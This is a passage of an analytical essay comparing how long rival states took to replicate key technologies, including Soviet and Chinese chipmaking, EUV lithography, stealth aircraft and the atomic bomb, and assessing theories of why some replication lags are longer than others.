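These problems could waste even a complete transfer of technology, as happened at a memory factory in Yerevan. The Soviet Union bought the factory from a Japanese company, which handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its capacity, because Soviet metals were poor. The Japanese company had stopped making this type of memory in 1976, so the plant was already out of date when it opened.

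Low output also made Soviet chipmaking harder to improve. Engineers learn which steps ruin chips sooner when their factory makes millions of them than when it makes a few thousand. In an interview quoted by Big Think, Miller points to the vast American civilian market, which had no Soviet equivalent.

Japan is good evidence that a follower can catch up while the leader is still advancing. In the mid-1980s, Japanese and American companies were both making 256,000-bit memory chips. The Japanese companies could trade freely with the West and sell to civilians. The CIA did not expect the Soviet Union to produce these chips until late in the decade.

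### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

By the 2010s, a country that wanted to make the most advanced chips had to match a whole chain of specialised suppliers as well as the chipmaker. The most difficult machine to copy is the one that prints the finest patterns. How fine a pattern it can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light:

- smallest half-pitch ≈ *k* *λ* / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, *λ* is the wavelength, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor *k* depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. Advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres.

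An EUV machine makes this light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000°C. Glass and air absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at about $250 million each. It depends on other specialists for important parts, including the German company Zeiss for the mirrors, which take months to make. A rival therefore needs the tacit knowledge of both ASML and its suppliers.

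ASML had a working prototype EUV machine in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one there. American controls widened in 2022 and also covered some older DUV machines.

### SMIC without EUV

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, uses DUV machines for its most advanced chips. It can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn, but every extra pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

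SMIC's newest process, N+3, has about the same transistor density as N6, a process from the Taiwanese company TSMC (Shilov, 2026, *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*). TSMC began volume production with N6 around the end of 2020, and chips made with N+3 appeared in Huawei phones in late 2025, so SMIC reached this density about five years after TSMC. Miller gave a similar figure of five to six years in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025).

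SMIC's N+3 process has more closely spaced metal wires than 18A, one of Intel's newest processes, but far fewer transistors in the same area. It is also slower and less energy-efficient than modern processes. Wire spacing alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether SMIC has caught up.

By September 2026 a Chinese institute had also made working next-generation "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. Shilov (2026), in *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, says a full Chinese process for manufacturing chips with them is still years away. Samsung began making such chips in 2022.

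A Chinese start-up hopes to avoid EUV by using materials only a few atoms thick. It opened a pilot line in July 2026 and aims to match 5-nanometre chips by 2029, according to Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*. The target deserves little weight for now because it is the company's own and the method is unproven.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

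China completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor in Shenzhen and produces EUV light. It had not made a working chip by December 2025, when Reuters reported on it, and still had not by August 2026, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

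Former ASML engineers built the prototype. Many were born in China and had recently retired, and they worked under false names. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light-source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been almost impossible without the ASML veterans.

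The team also salvaged parts from older ASML machines to study and bought others second-hand, sometimes through companies that hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from lithography machines while cameras film their desks.

Optics are the main weakness, because the team has struggled to get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Those dates would mean going from prototype to chips in three to five years, whereas ASML took 18. China knows that the method works, and it can study finished machines. But ASML's history suggests that producing the light is an early step. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work for ASML, told Reuters that the light source must also be powerful, reliable and clean.

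### Design, production and machines

China's lag depends on which part of the industry is under comparison.

| Achievement | Leader | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip designed for a 5-nanometre process | Apple, September 2020 | Huawei, October 2020 | about 1 month |
| Volume production at N6 density | TSMC, about the end of 2020 | SMIC, late 2025 | about 5 years |
| Working EUV prototype | ASML, 2001 | early 2025 | about 24 years |
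| Chips made with the country's or company's own EUV machine | ASML's customers, 2019 | target 2028, more likely 2030 | 9 to 11 years if China succeeds |

Huawei could match Apple's timing in 2020 because TSMC manufactured both companies' chips. American rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei's chips fell behind because its designers, though no less skilled than before, were limited to what SMIC could make.

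China is much more advanced in some chipmaking tools than in others. James reports that Chinese companies are strong in machines that etch wafers and deposit new layers. But they make only about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

Export controls have probably lengthened the production lag. Reuters' sources said the controls had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips, which Chinese AI companies also need. But the controls may shorten the lag in building chipmaking machines, since they give Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers they might otherwise have ignored.

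SMIC also has the large civilian market that Soviet chipmakers lacked. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 90.8 percent of it came from China (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Much of the unexpected demand was for power, specialty memory and controller chips, which generally do not need the newest processes. The figures are therefore better evidence that SMIC can pay for years of learning than that it makes many advanced chips.

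China is probably less far behind than the 24-year gap between prototypes suggests, because former ASML engineers can help it avoid problems that ASML had to solve. But the prototype doesn't show that China can build these machines on its own, because it uses ASML parts and restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. ASML has also kept improving its machines, and in December 2023 it shipped the first of a new generation that prints finer patterns. A Chinese machine that makes its first chips in 2030 would match what ASML's customers could do in 2019.

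## Stealth aircraft

The United States first flew a stealth aircraft in 1977. Russia's first known flight of a stealth fighter was in 2010 and China's was in 2011, even though American designers had taken part of the theory from a book published in Moscow. These gaps of about 33 years are longer than the gap for EUV machines, where China completed a prototype about 24 years after ASML did.

A stealth aircraft has a very small radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar waves back to the radar. The United States wanted such aircraft because Soviet-made air defences had shot down many American aircraft over Vietnam and many Israeli ones in the war of 1973. But most designers in the early 1970s thought that reducing the cross-section was hardly worth the effort. For a cross-section *σ*:

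- detection range ∝ *σ*^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only about 16 percent. To shorten the range to a tenth, designers have to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set this goal in 1974, according to Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021).

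### What Ufimtsev calculated

Pyotr Ufimtsev was a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute. When a radar wave hits metal, it drives electric currents across the surface, and these currents send out the reflected wave. The standard method of calculating the reflection, called physical optics, treats each exposed patch of metal as part of an endless flat sheet. This works in the middle of a large panel but not near an edge, where extra currents flow within about a wavelength of the edge. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, showed how to calculate what these extra currents add:

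- total reflection ≈ reflection predicted by physical optics + contribution of the edges

Ufimtsev found the second term without calculating the currents. Mathematicians already had an exact solution for a wave hitting an infinitely long wedge, and subtracting the physical-optics answer from it gives the contribution of the wedge's edge. Ufimtsev treated each short stretch of a real edge as part of such a wedge. For greater accuracy, he also included waves that travel from one edge to another and scatter again. He applied the method to simple shapes such as discs, cylinders and cones, and checked the results against experiments.

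On an ordinary aircraft, direct reflections from the body and wings are usually much stronger than the signal scattered by the edges. But if a designer tilts every surface so that the direct reflections miss the radar, the edges can produce much of the remaining signal. Physical optics alone would then give a badly wrong estimate of the radar return.

MiGFlug's *The Soviet Scientist Who Accidentally Gave America Stealth* says the Soviet military let the book appear because it saw no weapons value in the work. MiGFlug is a weak source, but the National Security Archive also says that the Soviet air force neither classified the work nor used it. The book's foreword mentioned that the results were of interest for radar, but it would have been hard to see how calculations about discs and cones could be used in a weapon, especially before computers could apply them to a whole aircraft.

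Scientists on both sides also published a good deal about radar reflections. Ufimtsev kept up with unclassified American papers. Stepanov's *Antiradar Camouflage*, a Soviet book that the United States translated, had a section on RATSCAT, the US Air Force's range for measuring radar cross-sections.

### From the book to the F-117

The US Air Force translated Ufimtsev's book in 1971. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret aircraft division, read the translation and took it to Ben Rich, the division's head. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes a passage from Rich's memoir in which Overholser explains that engineers could now calculate the reflections from a wing's surface and edge and combine them.

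Lockheed engineers began designing an aircraft made of flat panels in 1974, and wrote a computer program to predict its radar cross-section. They used flat panels because computers at the time could not handle curved surfaces, according to MiGFlug.

Lockheed needed much more than a computer program. Its managers put radar specialists in charge of the aircraft's shape, although Kelly Johnson, the founder of Skunk Works, insisted that aerodynamics come first. The resulting aircraft was unstable, so it needed a computer to adjust the controls faster than a pilot could. NASA and the Air Force had been developing computerized flight controls for more than a decade, and American universities had studied radar scattering since the 1950s. Ufimtsev's theory filled a gap in the research on scattering, but a country with only his book would still have been far from building a stealth aircraft.

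Northrop, Lockheed's competitor, used curved surfaces. It had set up its own radar physics group in the early 1960s, but its aerodynamics experts kept more influence over the design. The resulting compromise design lost the first contest to Lockheed in 1976. But curves were better for a long-range bomber, and Northrop won the B-2 contract in 1981. Its test aircraft, Tacit Blue, made 135 flights between 1982 and 1985 and showed that a curved aircraft could also have a very small radar cross-section.

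Rich's memoir made Ufimtsev's theory famous as Lockheed's discovery, but Westwick says Northrop in particular recognised its importance. In a foreword quoted by Monash University, Kenneth Mitzner, who worked on American stealth aircraft, recalls that he and a colleague sometimes sang "Go Ufimtsev" to the tune of a college football song.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1976 | Lockheed wins the contract for Have Blue, a small test aircraft |
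| December 1977 | Have Blue first flies |
| August 1980 | The Pentagon confirms that stealth technology exists |
| 1981 | The F-117, a stealth attack aircraft, first flies |
| 1983 | The F-117 enters service |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon reveals the F-117 to the public |
| December 1989 | F-117s first see combat, in Panama |
| January 1991 | F-117s attack Baghdad |

In the 1991 war against Iraq, the F-117 flew 2 percent of the attack missions but hit nearly 40 percent of the strategic targets, according to figures cited by Brow. Iraq shot none down. The Defense Department said 80 percent of the F-117s' bombs hit their targets, but congressional auditors later put the rate at 41 to 60 percent.

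### Why rivals took thirty years

Russia's first stealth fighter, the Sukhoi T-50, flew in January 2010 and later became the Su-57. China's J-20 followed in January 2011 but entered service first, in 2017. Russia's air force received its first production Su-57 in December 2020.

| Event | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a stealth aircraft | December 1977 | 33 years later | 32 years later |
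| First stealth combat aircraft in service | 1983 | 34 years later | 37 years later |
| First stealth fighter built for air combat in service | December 2005 | 12 years later | 15 years later |

The first two rows compare simple American aircraft with much more complex Chinese and Russian ones. The F-117 could not fly faster than sound and carried no radar, so the F-22, in the last row, is a fairer match for the J-20 and Su-57. But the F-117 could already evade radar, which is the defining capability of stealth aircraft. The lags also depend on counting the rivals' aircraft as stealthy. Their radar cross-sections are secret, so the true lags could be longer.

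Hiding the fact that stealth worked can explain only a few years of the long lag. Alan Brown, a Lockheed engineer quoted by Brow, said secrecy was meant partly to hide that someone had solved the problem, since nobody would spend much on a problem that looked unsolvable. But the Soviet Union had learned of the American programme from the trade press by 1975, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown publicly confirmed that the technology worked on 22 August 1980, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980) reported.

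The Pentagon kept the details secret for longer, so someone relying on the press would have known that stealth worked but not how well. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. By the fourth-root rule, the highest estimate implies a detection range about 47 times as long as the lowest.

In *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984), the CIA judged that Soviet scientists understood the theory of stealth about as well as American scientists did. The agency was certain that the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s, but thought that research had probably intensified in the early 1980s. It expected the Soviet Union to start by coating existing aircraft, which could reduce their radar reflection from the front to a tenth. Radar would still have detected them from that direction at 56 percent of the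 original range.

Stealth was less useful to the Soviet Union than to the United States, which relied heavily on aircraft that had to get past Soviet defences. The Soviet Union relied more on nuclear missiles and spent its money on air defence. According to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, the CIA believed by 1988 that a Soviet stealth programme had begun, but the collapse of the Soviet Union stalled it. On the index of national power that Brow uses, the Soviet Union had 16 to 17 percent of the world total in the 1980s, and Russia had 3 percent in 2007.

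According to Brow, Russia began work on the T-50 in 2002, 28 years after DARPA and the Air Force began their programme. Most of the 32-year lag between first flights had therefore passed before Russia started on the T-50. The earlier Soviet research evidently did not lead to an aircraft. China also started its own programme late, in the early 2000s.

Westwick puts more weight on manufacturing. Workers had to make panels with unprecedented precision, and many of the radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Lockheed and Northrop kept designers and production staff in the same building so that workers could tell the designers what they could not make. The CIA noted that progress in absorbing materials came largely from trial and error, so it depended on tacit knowledge that a physics book could not provide.

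The J-20 took about seven years to go from first flight to service and the Su-57 about 11, compared with about eight for the F-22, so these times don't clearly show a manufacturing problem. China also put the J-20 into service before its intended engine was ready. Manufacturing may have limited the stealth of the J-20 and Su-57 more than it delayed them.

### A wreck, a spy and stolen files

Serbian forces shot down an F-117 on 27 March 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief at the time, said in 2011 that Chinese agents had bought pieces of the wreck from local farmers. Even if they did, the wreck was of limited use. The aircraft's shape had been public for a decade, and its designers had used flat panels because of the limits of 1970s computers. Samples of the coating could have shown what it contained and saved some experiments,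 but not how to apply it precisely enough to a whole aircraft.

Noshir Gowadia's espionage is better documented, but it had little to do with stealth fighters. Gowadia was an engineer at Northrop from 1968 to 1986 and worked on the B-2. He made six trips to China between 2003 and 2005 to help design an exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile, according to the Air Force investigators' account, *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*. The nozzle reduced the missile's heat, which makes it harder to track with infrared sensors but not with radar.

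Gowadia's lawyers argued that he had given China only unclassified information, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011). The jury convicted him on 14 counts, including some for passing on classified information, and acquitted him on three. He may have saved China time on the missile, but the case is not evidence that he sped up the J-20.

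Hackers may have stolen more useful material. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to taking part in a conspiracy that stole data on American military aircraft between 2008 and 2014. Prosecutors said the targets included the F-22 and F-35. But the J-20 first flew in January 2011, little more than two years after the conspiracy began, so its basic design was probably settled before most of the thefts. The stolen data could have helped more with later versions, and there may have been earlier thefts that remain secret.

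None of these cases shows that China would have taken much longer to build a stealth fighter without the leaks. The Soviet atomic project had received a description of a working bomb before its crash programme was three months old, but the known leaks about stealth came decades after Have Blue, when China had already decided to build a stealth fighter or was about to.

### Does a counter end a lead?

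Brow dates the general American advantage from the mid-1980s to 2002, a little under 20 years. Brow ends it in 2002, long before any rival flew a stealth fighter, because Russia and China were by then developing ways to counter it.

A country defending against stealth aircraft has to make up for the lost detection range. If stealth cuts a radar's range to a tenth, the radar covers only a hundredth of the area, so the country would need about 100 times as many radars to cover the same territory. Using longer radio waves is cheaper than building that many radars. Shaping an aircraft works best when the aircraft is much larger than the wavelength, which Ufimtsev's method also assumes, so waves a metre or more long weaken the effect of shaping. But radars that use these waves have wide beams, as Britain's early radars did, so they can warn of an aircraft more easily than they can guide a missile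 to it.

The Serbian commander later credited a radar of this kind with detecting the F-117. The Americans had also made the aircraft easier to find by flying the same routes for days, so Brow does not treat the loss as the end of the advantage.

Brow's choice of 2002 is harder to defend. That year, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, published its first papers on "anti-access" strategies, which aim to keep American forces out of a region. The date marks when American analysts began to write about the problem, not when Russia or China could reliably shoot down a stealth aircraft. Some anti-access weapons also threaten airfields, which is as much a problem for ordinary aircraft as for stealthy ones.

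People have also expected counters to stealth too early. In 1980, congressional analysts feared that laser weapons would be ready by the time a stealth bomber entered service in the mid-1990s. The B-2 entered service in the 1990s, but the laser weapons were still not ready by the end of the decade.

A counter should not count as the end of a replication lag, because a country that can detect stealth aircraft still can't send its own aircraft past an enemy's radars. Similarly, Germany's Naxos receivers helped its fighters find British bombers but didn't give Germany a radar like the one the bombers carried. But a counter can end the leader's advantage, and a government deciding whether to pay for a lead may care more about that than about when a rival builds a copy.

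The advantage can also end against one opponent and continue against another. Brow says that stealth remained useful against weaker countries after 2002, and American B-2s bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without losing an aircraft. The raid is weak evidence of how B-2s would fare against Russia or China, because Israel had already been attacking Iran's air defences for more than a week.

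## Which channels and features explain the length of a lag

Russia flew its first stealth aircraft 32 years after the United States, but Britain detected an aircraft with radar about six months after the Americans did. For each of the eight cases, the table compares the same event in both countries and gives the time between the leader's achievement and the nearest rival's. The jet-engine lag is measured from the Nene's first test run to the first Soviet production aircraft with copies of it, so it looks somewhat too long.

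| Case | Event matched | Lag | Main channel | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | First test, United States to Soviet Union | 49 months | Espionage | Uranium supply and plutonium production |
| Hydrogen bomb | First two-stage test, United States to Soviet Union | 36 months | Independent work | Finding the two-stage principle |
| Radar | First pulsed radar to detect an aircraft, United States to Britain | 6 months | Independent work | When governments began to pay for it |
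| Jet engine | The Nene, Britain to Soviet Union | 44 months | Bought hardware | Getting an engine, then making its turbine blades |
| Intercontinental missile | First full-range flight, Soviet Union to United States | 15 months | Independent work, after both captured V-2s | Late American funding |
| Transistor | First working device, Bell Labs to Mataré and Welker in Paris | 6 months | Independent work | Supply of pure germanium |
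| Advanced chips | Volume production at the density of TSMC's N6 process, TSMC to SMIC | about 5 years | Bought machines | No access to EUV machines |
| Stealth aircraft | First flight, United States to Russia | 32 years | Independent work | A late start |

The median lag is about 40 months, but measuring by a different event can completely change the lag in a row. Germany took about 37 months to match the British magnetron, and the first Soviet integrated circuits came only about a year after the American ones.

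### Copying and independent work

In the three cases with lags of 15 months or less, the follower did its own work without waiting for news of the leader's success. The three followers that relied mainly on espionage or on hardware they had bought all took at least 44 months. One reason is that a follower cannot start copying until there is something to copy and a way to get it. The Soviet Union, for example, spent 26 of its 44 months without a Nene jet engine to copy.

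Hardware helped most when the follower already had a related industry, as Germany did for the magnetron and the Soviet Union did for the Nene but not for the V-2.

Espionage mattered most for the atomic bomb, where it pointed Soviet physicists towards a reactor they could build. It helped much less with the hydrogen bomb, because Soviet scientists had a central part of the answer for six years without seeing its importance. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes a case where spies got the right information but the follower lacked the tools to use it. The John Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could build.

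Publications mostly helped people who were already experts. Soviet physicists could use papers on fission because they had their own laboratories, and Lockheed could use Ufimtsev's book because the company had radar specialists and computers. The book helped the leader rather than a follower, so publishing research does not always shorten a lag.

Recruits mattered most when they had a skill that the follower lacked and the follower let them use it. Gordon Teal brought such a skill to Texas Instruments, and Nikolaus Riehl brought one to the Soviet uranium plant. The Soviet Union isolated its German missile engineers, however, and got little from them after 1947. A single expert probably matters less today. Gilli and Gilli note that about 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector could supply only a small part of what a rival needs. China's prototype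 EUV machine fits this argument, since China recruited a whole group of former ASML engineers.

### How much time the channels saved

The dates on which followers received something and built something are mostly on record. Claims about how much time a channel saved are counterfactual estimates, and the more credible ones are surprisingly similar:

- espionage on the atomic bomb: one to two years;
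- uranium oxide from Neustadt: one year;
- the British gift of the magnetron to the United States: two years;
- the sale of the Nene: two years.

Perhaps no single channel can save much more than two years, because another step soon becomes the slowest. Or perhaps people who have to guess tend to choose small round numbers. The licensing of the transistor is the only case with a proper comparison group, but that research measured the effect in patent citations rather than years.

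### Starting late and working slowly

It helps to split a lag into two parts:

- lag = start delay + effort time

The start delay is the time from the leader's success to the follower's full-scale start. It is negative if the follower starts before the leader succeeds. The effort time is the time from the follower's full-scale start to its own success.

For the atomic bomb, the Soviet start delay was about one month and the effort time was 48 months. For stealth, Russia's start delay was about 24 years and its effort time was about eight years, counting from the start of work on the T-50 in 2002. The stealth lag was about eight times as long as the atomic bomb lag, but the effort took only about twice as long. Earlier Soviet research on stealth may have made the later work easier, so eight years is probably too low.

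For the intercontinental missile, the American start delay was negative, because Convair received its first long-term contract about two and a half years before the R-7 flew. The United States took nearly four years from that contract to match the R-7.

### Testing seven features

Seven features might explain why some lags are longer than others. Two of them should mainly affect the start delay:

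- the follower's will to compete;
- visible proof that the technology works.

Four should mainly affect the effort time:

- a scientific base that both sides share;
- a bottleneck input;
- tacit manufacturing skill;
- the follower's prior industry.

The last is whether the follower has to match a fixed threshold or a moving frontier.

**Will to compete.** A weak will to compete reliably makes a lag longer. The Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s, and Japan's military neglected radar after an early start. But a strong will does not guarantee a short lag. The Soviet Union acquired thousands of Western chipmaking machines but never caught up. According to Gilli and Gilli, China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing an engine for its combat aircraft, yet the J-20 entered service in 2017 with an older, less powerful one.

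**Visible proof.** The Soviet Union began a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, but most of the other cases don't follow this pattern. Rivals matched radar and the transistor within months without knowing that anyone had succeeded. Brow treats the 1991 war against Iraq as the United States' demonstration of stealth to the world, yet Russia did not start work on the T-50 until 11 years later. Proof seems to matter mainly when doubt about feasibility holds a rival back.

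**Shared science.** In both cases with a six-month lag, the rivals worked from the same published physics with similar components. Soviet scientists also understood the theory behind the atomic bomb and stealth well, but took longer to match them. A shared scientific base may be necessary for a very short lag, but it is clearly not enough.

**Bottleneck inputs.** A lack of uranium slowed the Soviet atomic bomb, and a lack of EUV machines has slowed SMIC. The hydrogen bomb is the main exception, because the Soviet Union had the fuel and the plants but lacked an idea for the design. A bottleneck lasts only as long as the leader can control the supply. General Groves could not control uranium because it was too common, but EUV machines are easier to control because only ASML sells them.

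**Tacit skill.** Manufacturing skill explains slow production better than it explains a late first demonstration. Britain's General Electric Company learned the same transistor methods as its American competitors but was up to four years behind Western Electric. Modern turbine blades are another example, though the Nene jet engine was simple enough to copy in 18 months.

Some of the best evidence comes from the United States' effort to remade its own material for nuclear warheads, codenamed Fogbank. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. By the time it needed more, almost all the experts had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli report that making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that a country can lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, although poor records contributed to the problem along with lost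 experience.

Gilli and Gilli also cite a 2017 study estimating that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost $10 billion. This is weaker evidence, because much of the money would probably be spent on tools and suppliers rather than on relearning skills.

**Prior industry** is the best predictor of effort time. It explains why the Soviet Union copied the Nene and the V-2 at different speeds, and why General Electric worked quickly on Whittle's engine. The size of the economy predicts effort time less well. On the index of national power that Brow uses, the United States had 38 percent of the world total at the end of the Second World War and the Soviet Union had 12 percent in 1946, but the Soviet Union matched the bomb in about four years. Prior industry does not predict when a country will start, as German radar and Soviet stealth show.

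**Fixed or moving target.** Stealth had the longest lag, even though its basic capability, evading radar, was a fixed target. Transistors kept improving, but rivals matched the first one in six months and soon led in some newer types. Whether a technology keeps improving is therefore a poor predictor of how long the first match will take. Continued improvement matters more afterwards, because a follower that has matched one generation of chips still has to match the next.

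### Has complexity made copying harder?

Many scholars of international relations have assumed that latecomers can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. Gilli and Gilli argue that this works only if the follower can acquire the necessary skills and facilities without much trouble and the leader's know-how spreads easily. In their view, growing complexity has undermined both conditions.

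A follower's absorptive capacity is its skills and facilities, including laboratories, test equipment, trained workers and experience from earlier projects. A century ago, ordinary industry could supply most of it. Rolls-Royce made cars before the First World War, and it was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work on them. Modern weapons need much more specialised skills. For example, a stealth aircraft can become easier to detect if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

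Complexity also creates more ways for parts to interfere with one another. For an aircraft with *n* parts:

- possible pairs of parts = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. By this formula, 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs of parts never affect each other, so these figures are upper limits on the number of interactions.

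Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively low error rate. At that rate, the F-35's software would contain about 33,000 defects.

Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison of two attempts to copy a weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. The German navy had ignored intelligence about the ship and had little access to British technology, but Germany built comparable battleships within three to five years. China had far more help in copying the F-22 fighter. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it could buy Russian engines and hire foreign engineers. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged that after twenty years of work,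 China's J-20 was inferior to the F-22.

They chose China because copying should have been easy there if espionage and globalisation help as much as other scholars believe. China's difficulties are therefore stronger evidence that copying is hard, but the comparison has two weaknesses.

First, the German figure is counted from the British ship's entry into service, while the Chinese one is counted from the start of China's own programme. China's aircraft entered service 12 years after the leader's. That is still much longer than Germany took, and the Chinese aircraft was probably worse.

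Second, Germany had been building battleships for more than a decade, while China had built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli think both countries started with relatively low absorptive capacity. If Germany's was much higher, prior industry could explain the difference even if copying has not become harder.

Comparing how long each country's effort took is more persuasive. The United States took about twenty years to develop the F-22 and put it into service, and Gilli and Gilli say China took about as long with the J-20. Even if China started in the early 2000s, as others say, imitation saved it only about five years. Imitation also saved China 14 to 20 percent per aircraft, according to Gilli and Gilli, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent.

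The eight cases give their argument only modest support. The two longest lags are also the most recent, but most of the stealth lag was start delay. The intercontinental missile had a shorter lag than the atomic bomb, although it came later and was hardly simpler.

### Replies to Gilli and Gilli

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to Gilli and Gilli's article in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), which also includes Gilli and Gilli's answer. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) points out that if Gilli and Gilli are right, the advantage of moving first in military technology may be growing.

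The Soviet Union never matched American military technology, but CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that China might, because its technology was improving as fast as its economy was growing.

Testimony from 2014 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* disagrees more directly about what holds China back. It credits China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. It says manufacturing was no longer an obstacle and the weakness was in applied research. China's trouble with fighter engines suggests the testimony was too optimistic about manufacturing, at least for the hardest parts. But the testimony does illustrate how foreign technology can greatly improve a follower's weapons without making them equal to the leader's.

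### Money and organisation

Horowitz, a political scientist, asks how new ways of fighting spread, which is a broader question than how rivals copy a device. He calls his answer adoption-capacity theory. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that the spread of an innovation depends mainly on two things:

- financial intensity, meaning how much money and other resources it takes to adopt;
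- organisational capital, meaning how much capacity for change it demands of the adopter.

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation. Horowitz expects the cost to fall as information and experienced scientists spread, which would allow poorer countries to build them. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a lot of reorganisation, so most countries have preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

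The carrier also shows that an inventor can lose its lead when rivals use the same technology better. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) recounts that Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its navy at first saw the aircraft as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare.

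Unlike Gilli and Gilli, Horowitz explains the German response to *Dreadnought* by arguing that the ship made existing fleets obsolete, which helped newer naval powers because they had no large old fleet to replace or abandon. Both explanations could be true, so Germany's success is weaker evidence that copying used to be easy than it first appears.

The theory fits radar well. Germany had better radar sets and more resources, but Britain reorganised its air defence around radar. The theory fits the hydrogen bomb less well, because money could not reliably produce the missing idea, and China tested a two-stage bomb before France did.

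Horowitz also argues that technology from purely military research is generally harder to imitate. Stealth and the transistor fit this pattern, but radar and advanced chips do not. Radar had a lag of only six months even though it was a military secret, while advanced chips are commercial products and have a lag of five years.

Organisational capital is also hard to measure. Horowitz applied the theory to suicide bombing, using a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility. Gilli and Gilli object in H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. If scholars can choose the measure after seeing which groups adopted the tactic, they can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

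### Brow's four variables

Brow compared radar, atomic weapons and stealth on four variables:

- political context, such as whether two or many great powers compete;
- scientific capacity, industry and resources;
- security, meaning how well a state protects its secrets;
- systemic integration, meaning how well a state combines the technology with other systems and a strategy.

He finds integration decisive in two of the three cases. Britain linked radar to the control of its fighters, and the United States combined stealth with precision-guided bombs. He thinks integration mattered less for atomic weapons, because both superpowers built their whole strategies around them and neither gained an edge from integration.

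Brow ranks integration first, followed by an unstable political environment. He ranks industry and secrecy lower, because he assumes that any serious competitor has the industry and that secrecy adds only a little time. But he studied contests between great powers, so his cases can't show how much industry matters. His view of secrecy also seems to conflict with his account of stealth, where he says secrecy guaranteed the American advantage until 1991.

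Brow measures how long a state benefits from a technology, so integration can be decisive in his analysis without explaining any of the lags in the table. He calls his overall answer, "it depends", wholly unsatisfying.

### How far eight cases can support a rule

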